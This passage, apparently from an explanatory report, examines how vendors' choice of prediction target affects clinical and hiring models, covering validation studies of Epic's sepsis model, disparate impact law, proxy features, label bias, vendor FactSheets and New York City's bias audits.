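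Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The records came from three health organisations whose names are not public. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. But hospitals bill differently, and clinicians miss cases. Karandeep Singh, who later helped test the model, said Epic had in essence trained it to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

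The model's features included antibiotics. An antibiotic order is a strong sign that a doctor already suspects an infection, so a model can do well on such records by relying on the doctors' suspicions.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Singh, Andrew Wong and their colleagues published a test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, using a definition of sepsis closer to that of the federal health agencies, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's cut-off of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of alerts were correct. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, 7% of all patients with the condition.

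Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low cut-off, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag many possible cases, and had left out the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. It said each health system must balance missed cases against false alarms for each type of user. It also said doctors might have missed the 183 patients without the model.

Epic was right that the cut-off is a judgement for the hospital. But the cut-off of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and a higher one would have missed even more patients. Changing the cut-off also could not have improved the AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong. He thought the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts.

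Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then asked how much of the model's performance came from following the doctors. In 77,582 stays at the same hospital, they looked for the first sign of treatment: antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. In 85% of sepsis cases, one of these came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The table gives results at three stages, counting a score of 6 or more as an alert.

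| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis patients the model flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all the stays, so a patient flagged before treatment began was hardly more likely to have it than anyone else, even though hospitals buy such a model for its early warnings. Some of the fall may come from early scores having fewer test results to draw on, instead of from the model's reliance on doctors' orders.

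Other hospitals had similar trouble. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and put the model's AUROC at 0.65, with results that varied far more between hospitals than chance would explain. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, researchers from three universities found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, and these are the hospitals where a good warning would be most useful.

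### The redesigned model

Epic started work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. Epic released version 2 in 2022. The new target is Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train the model on their own records.

To apply Sepsis-3 to hospital records, researchers look for signs of organ failure around the time a doctor ordered both a body fluid culture and antibiotics. The label therefore still depends partly on doctors' suspicions. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out that the label leaves out patients with sepsis whom nobody treated, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

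Version 2 is clearly better than version 1. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had trained version 2 on their own patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 at the same sites. When they counted only scores from before the doctors' first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, version 2's range dropped slightly, to 0.80–0.90.

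But the same score meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a cut-off of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. At these cut-offs, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. A hospital that used another hospital's cut-off could end up with a balance of missed cases and false alarms that neither had chosen.

Local training leaves many choices with the vendor. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) describe how Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, trained version 2 on about 250,000 of its own encounters. Epic had already fixed the type of model, its inputs and the training settings. Dutta and colleagues tested one set of scores against three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition behind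 federal quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under a definition made for public health surveillance. At any cut-off, though, the share of alerts that were correct was highest under Sepsis-3. A vendor could truthfully quote any of these results, so a buyer would need to know which definition matched its reason for buying.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on how evaluators count its scores. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 without local training on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The usual method, which takes one score per stay, gave an AUROC of 0.86. It used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else, so it ignored any alert that came too early for a patient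 who later developed sepsis. When they instead checked, for each hour of a stay, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62.

At a cut-off of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, there were 6 false alerts for each true one by the usual method and 24 by the hourly method. By the reasoning above, responding to every alert makes sense only if the hospital considers a miss at least 6 times as bad as a false alarm by the usual method, or 24 times as bad by the hourly one. The hourly result may be unusually poor. Dutta and colleagues also evaluated individual predictions over the next eight hours and found an AUROC of 0.84, but their version was trained locally and their method differed in other ways.

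Hospitals can also change the outcome after the sale. Many let staff mute alerts for a while after a false alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting after each alert, the hourly AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because muting after early false alarms silenced later, correct ones.

In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic responded that the combined studies mostly concerned its first-generation models. That is a fair point about the current product, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, according to Epic figures cited by Wong and colleagues.

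### What the vendor wants to sell

A vendor may prefer a model that suits every customer reasonably well to one that suits a few customers very well, since one product is cheaper to build and maintain. It may also prefer scores that customers find plausible, because staff who disagree with a tool will stop using it. Both motives could affect training. Billing codes, for instance, are a convenient label for a product meant for hundreds of hospitals, because every hospital produces them. Version 1 of the sepsis model used billing codes and had the same fixed weights at every hospital. Epic may have made these choices for commercial reasons, but that is conjecture, and limited data or the engineers' habits would explain them equally well.

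The documented evidence concerns sales. The news outlet STAT found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. The payments were part of an "honor roll" programme that began in 2017. Epic responded that its sepsis model saves lives, and cited a 22% reduction in sepsis mortality after the hospital group Prisma Health began using it. That figure does not isolate the model's effect, because other changes in care can also reduce deaths.

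The payments gave hospitals a reason to adopt the model that was unrelated to how well it worked for their patients, but they are not evidence that Epic trained it differently. Showing that would require internal records, such as an email in which a manager turned down a more accurate candidate model because it would be harder to sell.

### Products built on another company's language model

Some vendors start from a language model, a system for producing text that another company has already trained. That company first trained the model to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, then to give answers that people rate highly. Suppose the vendor in the hotel example replaces its ranking tool with one of these models. The vendor writes instructions asking for a score from 0 to 100 for each application, and perhaps trains the model further on its earlier clients' records.

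The vendor can tell the hotel group about its own instructions and added training. It usually cannot describe the text, ratings or rejected candidates behind the language model, because the company that built it has not shared them. Sharma and Molamohammadi observe that employers often get summaries instead of detailed documentation, and this applies to the vendor too, since it is also a buyer.

If the vendor has only written instructions for an existing model, the score may have no target, because nobody trained the system to match its numbers to a recorded outcome such as staying for a year. The system produces a score of 70 by continuing a text in which the vendor requested a number, and that score need not correspond to a 70% chance of anything. Until someone compares the scores with what happened to real employees, nobody knows how a cut-off at 70 balances wasted interviews against overlooked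 applicants. The system may also favour a certain style of writing or a familiar employer because of training the vendor never saw.

The language-model company can also replace its system with a newer one. The scores may then shift even though the vendor's instructions stay the same, and last year's certificate no longer covers the product in use. A careful vendor can keep to one version for as long as the company offers it, and rescore a fixed set of old applications with known outcomes before moving to the next.

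A vendor that does its own training can name the target it trained for, but that training does not remove what the system learned earlier. If the vendor trains the system to predict who stays for a year, it can truthfully tell the hotel group that this is the target and still be unable to explain why two applicants with the same work history received different scores.

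## How does a neutral-looking target produce unequal effects?

A target such as "stays for a year" can put one group at a disadvantage even though it doesn't mention race or sex. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that counts employees as good if they are rarely late. This standard disadvantages people with an immigrant background if they tend to live further from work.

American courts have dealt with neutral-looking rules of this kind for more than fifty years, and vendors still test their models with concepts from those cases.

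### The diploma rule at Duke Power

The idea of disparate impact goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for jobs that only white employees had held before. White applicants met these requirements far more often than Black applicants, who had long received an inferior education in segregated schools. A vice president testified that the company expected the requirements to improve the overall quality of its workforce. But the company had not seriously studied whether they were related to job performance, and employees who met neither requirement were doing the same jobs satisfactorily.

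The Supreme Court accepted the lower court's finding that Duke Power had not intended to discriminate. The company even paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The Court still ruled unanimously against it, because Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. The Court wrote that a test must "measure the person for the job, and not the person in the abstract". Duke Power wanted better workers and used a diploma as a proxy, but it had never checked whether people with diplomas did the job better.

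Congress later wrote the doctrine into the statute. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) describes the steps in such a case. The plaintiff first shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it relates to the job and that the business needs it, which is the business necessity defence. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an available alternative that had less disparate impact and served the employer's legitimate needs.

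Suppose the hotel group's ranking tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women, and a rejected applicant sues. Showing the unequal effect requires the selection rate for each sex, which the hotel group can calculate if it records applicants' sex. To justify the tool, the group needs evidence that staying for twelve months matters in a front-desk job and that the score predicts who will stay that long. To show that a better alternative existed, the applicant needs to know what other models the vendor could have supplied. The vendor has most of the evidence about both the justification and the alternatives.

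### What the four-fifths ratio can and cannot settle

The ratio of the two selection rates is 21/30, or 0.70, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule. But under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), which contains the rule, a smaller difference can still count against an employer if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

The exceptions are needed because the ratio alone does not show whether a gap could be due to chance. If 100 men and 100 women apply, the tool passes 30 men and 21 women, a ratio of 0.70. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven, even if the tool treated the sexes alike. With 1,000 of each and the same pass rates, the ratio is still 0.70, but chance is no longer a plausible explanation. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply and the tool passes 30% of the men and 27% of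 the women, the ratio is a comfortable 0.90, yet chance would almost never produce such a gap.

The ratio also depends on the cut-off. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the women's curve sits just low enough to give pass rates of 30% for men and 21% for women. If the hotel group keeps the same model but raises the cut-off until only 5% of men pass, about 2.7% of women pass and the ratio drops to 0.54. If it lowers the cut-off until 70% of men pass, about 60% of women pass and the ratio rises to 0.85. A vendor can therefore honestly report that a tool passes at one cut-off when it would fail at the cut-off the buyer uses.

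Computer scientists have often defined disparate impact by the ratio because it is easy to calculate. In law, the ratio is only evidence for the first step of a disparate impact case. The rule's future is uncertain because the Office of Legal Counsel (2026) at the US Justice Department has concluded that the guidelines containing it rest on an unconstitutional reading of the statute.

### Deleting the protected characteristic

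Vendors usually can't prevent unequal effects by removing race or sex from the data before training, because the other features together can predict the deleted attribute.

Suppose half of the people in the vendor's training records are women, and each application form shows whether the person has worked part-time, had a career break or worked in a care home. Each of these is true of 40% of the women and 20% of the men, independently of the others. Someone with a career break is twice as likely to be a woman as a man, which is a weak clue alone, but the odds multiply when clues are combined. The probability of being a woman is 89% for someone with all three (odds of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, to 1) and 30% for someone with none.

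Suppose that 60% of the men and 42% of the women stayed for a year, perhaps because the hotels' shifts were hard to combine with childcare, and that the three facts predict staying only because they are correlated with sex. A model that never sees anyone's sex will still learn to predict about a 44% chance of staying for people with all three facts and 55% for people with none. It learns this without being told to look for women, because training rewards whatever predicts the label, and in these records a person's sex does. A man with a career break, part-time work and a care-home job also gets the lower score.

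### Certifying the data instead of the model

If proxy features are the problem, an outsider could check for them without seeing the model. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) describes how. In the paper's scenario, Alice, who might be an employer, makes decisions with a secret algorithm, and Bob has to verify that her decisions could not have a disparate impact. Bob has the data, including the protected characteristic, and tries to predict that characteristic from the other features. If he can't, no algorithm that uses only those features can treat the groups very differently.

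Bob measures his success by the balanced error rate, the average of his error rates for the two groups. If most applicants are men, guessing "man" every time has an accuracy above 50%, but its balanced error rate is 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

The link to the four-fifths rule takes only a few lines. Let β be the share of women whom Alice's algorithm selects and π the share of men. Bob can use her decisions as a crude guess at sex, calling everyone she selects a man and everyone she rejects a woman. He is then wrong about a share β of the women and a share 1 − π of the men, so

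balanced error rate = (β + 1 − π)/2.

If Alice's decisions break the four-fifths rule, β is at most 0.8π, so π is at least 1.25β. Substituting this gives

balanced error rate ≤ 1/2 − β/8.

So whenever disparate impact is possible, sex is predictable at least this well. With β at 21%, the threshold is 0.474. Using the hotel tool's own decisions to predict sex gives an error rate of (0.21 + 0.70)/2, or 0.455, which is below the threshold, as expected for a tool that breaks the rule. If the best possible predictor of sex had an error rate above 0.474, no tool that selected 21% of women from those data could have broken the rule.

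The certificate covers any decision that Alice computes from the data Bob examined, whatever her motives. But Feldman and colleagues assume that she is not using the protected characteristic while denying it. They concede that a lying Alice might be more plausible, but say she would be much harder to detect. The certificate also doesn't cover a vendor's tool that uses information Bob never received, such as an interview recording.

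The test has other limits. Bob can only try the predictors he has, so if he fails to predict sex, a vendor with better software might still succeed. The test also weakens at low selection rates. If Alice selects 2% of women, the threshold is 0.4975, which Bob would have to distinguish from the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Feldman and colleagues point out that a company under investigation could exploit this by interviewing many people from the protected group without hiring them, which lowers that group's selection rate. Finally, a data set that fails the test makes disparate impact possible, but a particular model trained on it may have none.

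Feldman and colleagues also propose a repair that alters the other features until they no longer reveal the protected characteristic, while keeping as much useful information as possible. The repair does not change the labels, which is a serious limitation if the labels are biased.

### When the target is biased as well

Labels often record people's past judgements. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program to sort applicants and trained it on earlier admissions decisions. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the school's selectors apparently had.

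Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, studied how biased labels and proxy features interact. They used five public data tables about people or places and two public collections of medical images. In the training data, they switched some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels, such as high income or good credit, to unfavourable ones. They did not change the test data.

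Their main measure was the gap in true positive rates. For each group, they calculated the share of people with the favourable outcome for whom the model predicted it, then subtracted the disadvantaged group's share from the advantaged group's. To measure proxy strength, they trained another model to predict each person's group from the other features and calculated its AUROC. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

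| Data set and characteristic | AUROC for guessing the group | Gap with original labels | Gap with 20% switched | Gap with all switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Income, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Violent crime rates, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Income, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
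| Credit risk, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Reoffending, ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Biased labels widened the gap between groups most where the data contained strong proxies for the protected characteristic. In the two data sets with the weakest proxies, even switching every favourable label made no statistically significant difference to the gap. This pattern alone would be weak evidence, because data sets differ in many other ways. But the researchers also removed the features most closely linked to the protected characteristic, one at a time, and the switched labels widened the gap less as the proxies weakened.

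If the model can identify members of the disadvantaged group, it can learn that they rarely get the favourable label and lower only their scores. If it can't distinguish the groups, the false labels lower the scores of everyone with similar features. In the employment, credit and reoffending data, the advantaged group's true positive rate fell too. Removing proxies therefore spreads some of the harm from a bad target without eliminating it, and a buyer who looked only at the gap between groups would miss this.

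Ceccon and colleagues also tested a popular explanation for unfair models, that the training data contain too few people from the disadvantaged group. Removing the group entirely from training widened the gap significantly in only two of the eight comparisons. When 20% of the group's favourable labels were false, the gap was slightly smaller in six of the eight comparisons if the group was left out than if it was included, though most of those differences were within the variation between runs. If the target is biased, a vendor's assurance that its training data are diverse is therefore little evidence that the model is fair.

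These experiments added artificial errors to well-known research data. Real label bias seldom consists of randomly flipped labels, and the original labels, which were treated as correct in testing, may already have been biased. In the hospital study, the tool was not given patients' race but learned to predict costs that differed by race, which suggests that the mechanism also operates in commercial products.

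### Equally accurate models with different effects

The size of a disparity also depends on which model the vendor keeps, as with versions A and B of the hotel group's tool. Even equally accurate models can differ in this way, because accuracy measures how many people a model gets wrong, regardless of who they are.

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to the hotel group. Two versions of the tool agree on 900 of them, passing 115 men and 90 women. The other 100 applicants, half of them men, are borderline. Each version passes 50 of these and judges half of the 100 correctly, so the two versions have the same overall accuracy. But the first passes 35 men and 15 women from the borderline group, while the second passes 20 men and 30 women. In total, the first version passes 150 men and 105 women, which are the 30% and 21% from before. The second passes 135 men and 120 women, or 27% and 24%, which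 raises the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's from 0.70 to 0.89.

Differences like this can arise by accident. Training usually involves some randomness, such as which records the software sets aside for testing and the order in which it processes the rest. A vendor can therefore train many models, discard any that are not accurate enough, and keep the one with the smallest disparity. American lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative. Sceptics object that the search could go on forever, because the next model might always be a little fairer. The law does not precisely define how much effort is enough.

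*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when a firm should stop searching for a less discriminatory model. The firm decides what it costs to train one more model and what a given reduction in the gap between selection rates is worth to it. It keeps training models as long as the expected improvement from the next one is worth more than the cost. The expected improvement is the probability that the next model beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does.

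The firm knows neither number, but it can put a ceiling on both. After t models, the probability of beating the best so far is, with confidence 1 − δ, no more than

1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)).

The improvement can't exceed the current gap, since the best possible result is no gap at all. Suppose a vendor has trained 100 models, the smallest gap is 6 percentage points, and it wants 95% confidence, so δ is 0.05. The formula gives 7.4%, and 7.4% of 6 is 0.44. One more model would narrow the gap by at most 0.44 points on average. If the best gap were still 6 points after 1,000 models, the ceiling would be 0.06 points. (When firms measure the gap on a limited sample, the guarantee needs a further assumption about how much of a low figure is luck.)

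Hays and colleagues tested the rule on public data about income, employment and mortgages. Across thousands of retrained models, the gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. After about 60 models, and in several cases after only ten, each new model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point. The rule tended to stop tens of models later than a firm with perfect information would have, but the extra models cost very little, since training about four million models in the experiment cost roughly $165.

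Commercial results will probably be less favorable. The study trained each model on at most 3,000 records, and Hays and colleagues expect models trained on larger samples to vary less and cost more. In one combination of method and data, choosing the model with the smallest gap could have reduced accuracy by about 5%. A buyer could also easily overlook that retraining repeats a procedure the vendor has already fixed, usually including the target. A hospital vendor could retrain its cost model a million times, prove that further retraining was pointless, and never try the chronic-conditions target that nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. Hays and colleagues acknowledge that their rule covers only one part of a larger search.

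The vendor can run this search because it controls the training, but the buyer of a ready-made product usually cannot. The buyer can ask the vendor how many versions it trained, how far their selection rates differed and why it kept this one. A vendor that never calculated selection rates by group cannot answer the last two questions, and may not have realised it was making a choice.

### Why nobody notices

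A disparity of this kind can persist for years without anyone hiding it, because no single organisation has the information to see it. The buyer can follow up the people it accepted, but only the vendor has the model, and the vendor often doesn't learn whom a client hired or how they did.

One or both parties may also lack data on protected groups. Without knowing who is a man and who is a woman, the hotel group can't calculate the 30% and 21%, Bob can't run his test, and the vendor can't tell which of its models has the smallest gap. *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* (Barocas, Bradley and colleagues, 2017) describes a paradox in which an organisation has to collect information that would make intentional discrimination easy in order to prevent unintentional discrimination. The organisation may also hesitate because of the cost, applicants' privacy or the fear that collecting the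 data will look like an admission of wrongdoing. An organisation that deletes race and sex from every record, even with good intentions, can't find out whether the deletion prevented discrimination.

Public data are also becoming scarcer. For six decades, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US job discrimination law, has used employers' reports on the race and sex of their workers to look for signs of discrimination. It voted 2–1 in December 2026 to stop collecting them, according to *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026). The reports covered workers, not applicants, so they could not show a hiring tool's selection rates, but they could prompt someone to ask why the racial or sex makeup of a company's new employees had changed.

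### When the groups really do differ

A vendor accused of disparate impact may reply that its model is accurate and that, if fewer women than men stay for a year, an accurate model will pass fewer women. On this view, any fault lies with the shifts or the childcare. Barocas and colleagues accept that results can be unequal because groups differ in qualities the employer may legitimately seek. They add that this can be very hard to distinguish from bias, especially for a researcher without direct access to the model or its training data.

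The objection is a good one against anyone who treats a ratio of 0.70 as proof of discrimination, and the business necessity defence allows for it. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in the Duke Power case that Congress had not commanded employers to prefer less qualified people because of their minority origins.

But groups can differ on the target without differing in what the buyer cares about. Black and white applicants at Duke Power differed in how often they held diplomas, and the company lost its case because it could not show that diplomas had anything to do with the work. Similarly, a vendor that shows its model predicts the target accurately has not shown that the target measures what the buyer cares about. The hotel group would need a separate measure of good work, such as guests' ratings or supervisors' assessments, and would have to consider whether those were biased too.

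Even if women at the hotels really were less likely to stay, and staying mattered, the size of the gap would still depend partly on which version of the model the vendor chose. The two versions above are equally accurate, but one has a ratio of 0.70 and the other 0.89, and that difference isn't due to any fact about men and women.

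## What do vendors' documents and certificates reveal, and why do buyers not learn more?

A buyer that wants to know which target a vendor chose, or how many versions it discarded, usually starts with the vendor's documents. Several organisations have designed standard forms so that every vendor answers the same questions. One form widely used in American local government is the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet. State and local governments formed the coalition in 2023, and it now has more than 600 member bodies. It keeps a searchable register of completed sheets, and a vendor that wants to join has to fill one in.

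### What vendors write on the form

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) is the first study of the vendors' answers. The researchers analysed 39 completed FactSheets, each answering 23 open questions, and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers also scored the sheets from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information), using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit.

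Vendors were best at describing what their products were for. Of the 39 sheets, 16 got the top score on intended use and its limits, while 22 got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote that it had used "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet", which could describe almost any system. In another ten sheets, vendors named a type of data, such as old project files from permit offices, but rarely the places or people the data came from.

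Performance results were just as scarce. Vendors gave none in 21 sheets, although they mentioned a measure in 18 of those. One vendor reported 90% accuracy from internal testing without describing the test. Another answered with a commercial benefit, a 70 to 90% cut in the time staff spend writing reports. No vendor described its performance testing in enough detail for the top score.

Many of these products were chatbots, writing assistants or image-recognition systems, so the figures are only indirect evidence about models that score people. The vendors had also chosen to join a scheme that promotes disclosure, so vendors outside it may well disclose less.

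The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has no question about which recorded outcome the model learned to predict. The closest questions cover the system's function and purpose, how the vendor trained it and on what data, and its outputs. The vendor in the hotel example could answer all of them honestly by writing that the tool ranks applicants so that hotels can find the best front-desk staff, that it learned from 20,000 application forms and a record of how each person turned out, and that it returns a score between 0 and 1 with an accuracy of 78%. A careful reader would still not know that "how each person turned out" means whether the person stayed for twelve months.

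The form covers some other parts of the objective better. It includes a question about the default settings of any feature the buyer can configure, and the answer should reveal a suggested cut-off. Another question is whether the agency can review any existing study of bias, accuracy or disparate impact. But no question covers how heavily the vendor weighted each kind of error, or which versions it rejected.

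### Why vendors hold back

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that anything they write to a public body could reach a competitor through a freedom-of-information request. This risk most worried small firms without their own lawyers. They regard their methods, such as the instructions they write for a language model, as their main advantage over rivals. Many also build on another company's model and cannot describe training data they have never seen.

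The register also serves as advertising, which gives vendors a reason to fill the sheets with praise. Some buyers are content with that. A finance specialist in a small city told the researchers that staff didn't want technical detail and only wanted to know how a product would solve their problem.

These reasons better explain vendors' silence about methods than their silence about targets. If a competitor learned that the hotel vendor predicts twelve-month retention, it would gain very little, because it would still need the records, features and code. HireVue has competitors too, yet it discloses its target. A vendor may stay vague about its target simply because "finds the best staff" sells better than "predicts who will still be here in a year". That is a guess, and Kuehnert and colleagues did not try to infer intentions from what vendors wrote.

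Kuehnert and colleagues still see a use for the sheets, which they think work best as the start of a conversation in which the vendor gradually discloses more. One vendor answered the question about poor operating conditions by writing that results "totally depend on the use case". That answer doesn't help assess the product, but the agency can respond by describing its own use and asking again. A city privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the city not to use the answer against it. The researchers therefore advise cities to plan for follow-up questions. They also advise the coalition not to certify a product's quality based on its sheet alone, since the coalition's review mostly checks that the sheet is complete.

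The argument is persuasive for a buyer who knows what to ask next, but a hotel manager who has never heard of a model's target will probably read "a record of how each person turned out" and ask no further questions.

### What a true certificate leaves open

Certificates are based on tests, so they seem more reliable than a vendor's description. But a test has to compare the model's scores with some outcome, and that outcome is nearly always the vendor's own target.

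A short calculation shows how little can follow from the result. Suppose both the target and the purpose are yes-or-no matters: whether an employee stays for a year, and whether the employee is good at the job. Let a be the share of people for whom the model predicts the target correctly, and q the share for whom the target agrees with the purpose. The model is right about the purpose when both of these hold for a person, and also when both fail, because the two mistakes then cancel out. If a and q add up to at least 1, the model's accuracy on the purpose must lie between

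a + q − 1 and 1 − |a − q|.

In the hotel vendor's certificate, a is 0.78. Suppose staying for a year agrees with being good at the job for 70% of employees, so q is 0.70. The tool's accuracy at finding good employees could then be anywhere from 48%, which is no better than a coin toss, to 92%, which would be excellent. The certificate would be true in either case. Testing on ten times as many records would make the 78% more precise but would not reveal q. Similarly, the actuaries' comparison by cost could not expose the fault in Impact Pro.

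Certificates of fairness that compare error rates share this weakness, because an error is a disagreement with the label. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes an experiment by Sariola and colleagues with data from a large field study of age discrimination in hiring. They adjusted the data so that favourable outcomes were equally common in each group, and the resulting models looked unbiased by the usual measures. When they corrected the biased labels in the test data, a disparity of 10% appeared. In some conditions, the correction changed which group the model seemed to disadvantage.

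An auditor can avoid using the labels by comparing only how often the tool selects people from each group. New York City took this approach in the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software.

### New York City's bias audit

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results.

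DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and each combination of sex and category. The auditor then expresses the results as impact ratios, as in the four-fifths rule. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

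Comparing how often each group scores above the median can be misleading. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to the hotel group, and 250 of each score above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates no disparity. But if the hotel group interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 80 of those are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25. Before enforcement began, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that the measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They worked for Holistic AI, a company that conducts such audits.

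The audit also does not cover what the score means. One of the rule's worked examples concerns an employer that scores applicants for "culture fit". The example gives the scoring rate for every group, but not what culture fit consists of or which outcome the tool learned to predict. A tool that scored applicants at random would do very well on such an audit if enough people applied. One commenter on the draft, in New York City's *Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, objected that a bias test has to consider whether the scores are valid, and predicted misleading results if it did not.

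*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes audits under the law that go beyond the minimum by also examining a company's governance and risk assessment. But an employer can still comply by buying an audit that covers only the ratios.

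According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), Local Law 144 requires no specific action after an audit, even if the result is poor, although laws against discrimination still apply. In the culture-fit example, white applicants have an impact ratio of 0.58 and Asian women 0.33, and an employer that published those figures would have met its duty under Local Law 144.

### One ratio for many employers

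An auditor may pool the records of several employers that use the same tool, even if those employers were hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer that has already used the tool may rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records. One that has never used it may rely entirely on other employers' records.

Suppose employers X and Y use the same tool, and an auditor pools their results for two groups of applicants.

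| | Group 1 selected | Group 2 selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 270 of 900 (30%) | 243 of 900 (27%) | 0.90 |
| Employer Y | 30 of 100 (30%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 258 of 1,000 (25.8%) | 0.86 |

Y can publish the pooled ratio of 0.86, which is above the four-fifths threshold, although it selects people from group 2 half as often as people from group 1. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as Y's only about 1 or 2 times in 100. The pooled ratio is an average of X's and Y's ratios, weighted by how many of the people selected from group 1 each supplied. X supplied nine-tenths of them, so the result is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.86. A small employer's own selections therefore have almost no effect on the ratio it publishes.

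Y's ratio could be lower because Y uses a higher cut-off, recruits for a different job, or has applicants who differ from X's in ways that affect the model's scores. A pooled audit hides these differences from both Y and its applicants, unless Y calculates its own figures.

Pooling has a sensible justification, because an employer that hires eight people a year can't calculate a meaningful ratio from its own records. ADP, which sells payroll and hiring software, told the department that separate audits would duplicate work and burden small and medium-sized businesses, according to DCWP's *Hearing Transcript Automated Employment Decision Tools*. The rule requires only the pooled result, but an employer of Y's size could reasonably publish its own ratio next to it, with a warning about the small numbers.

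### What people found when they looked for the audits

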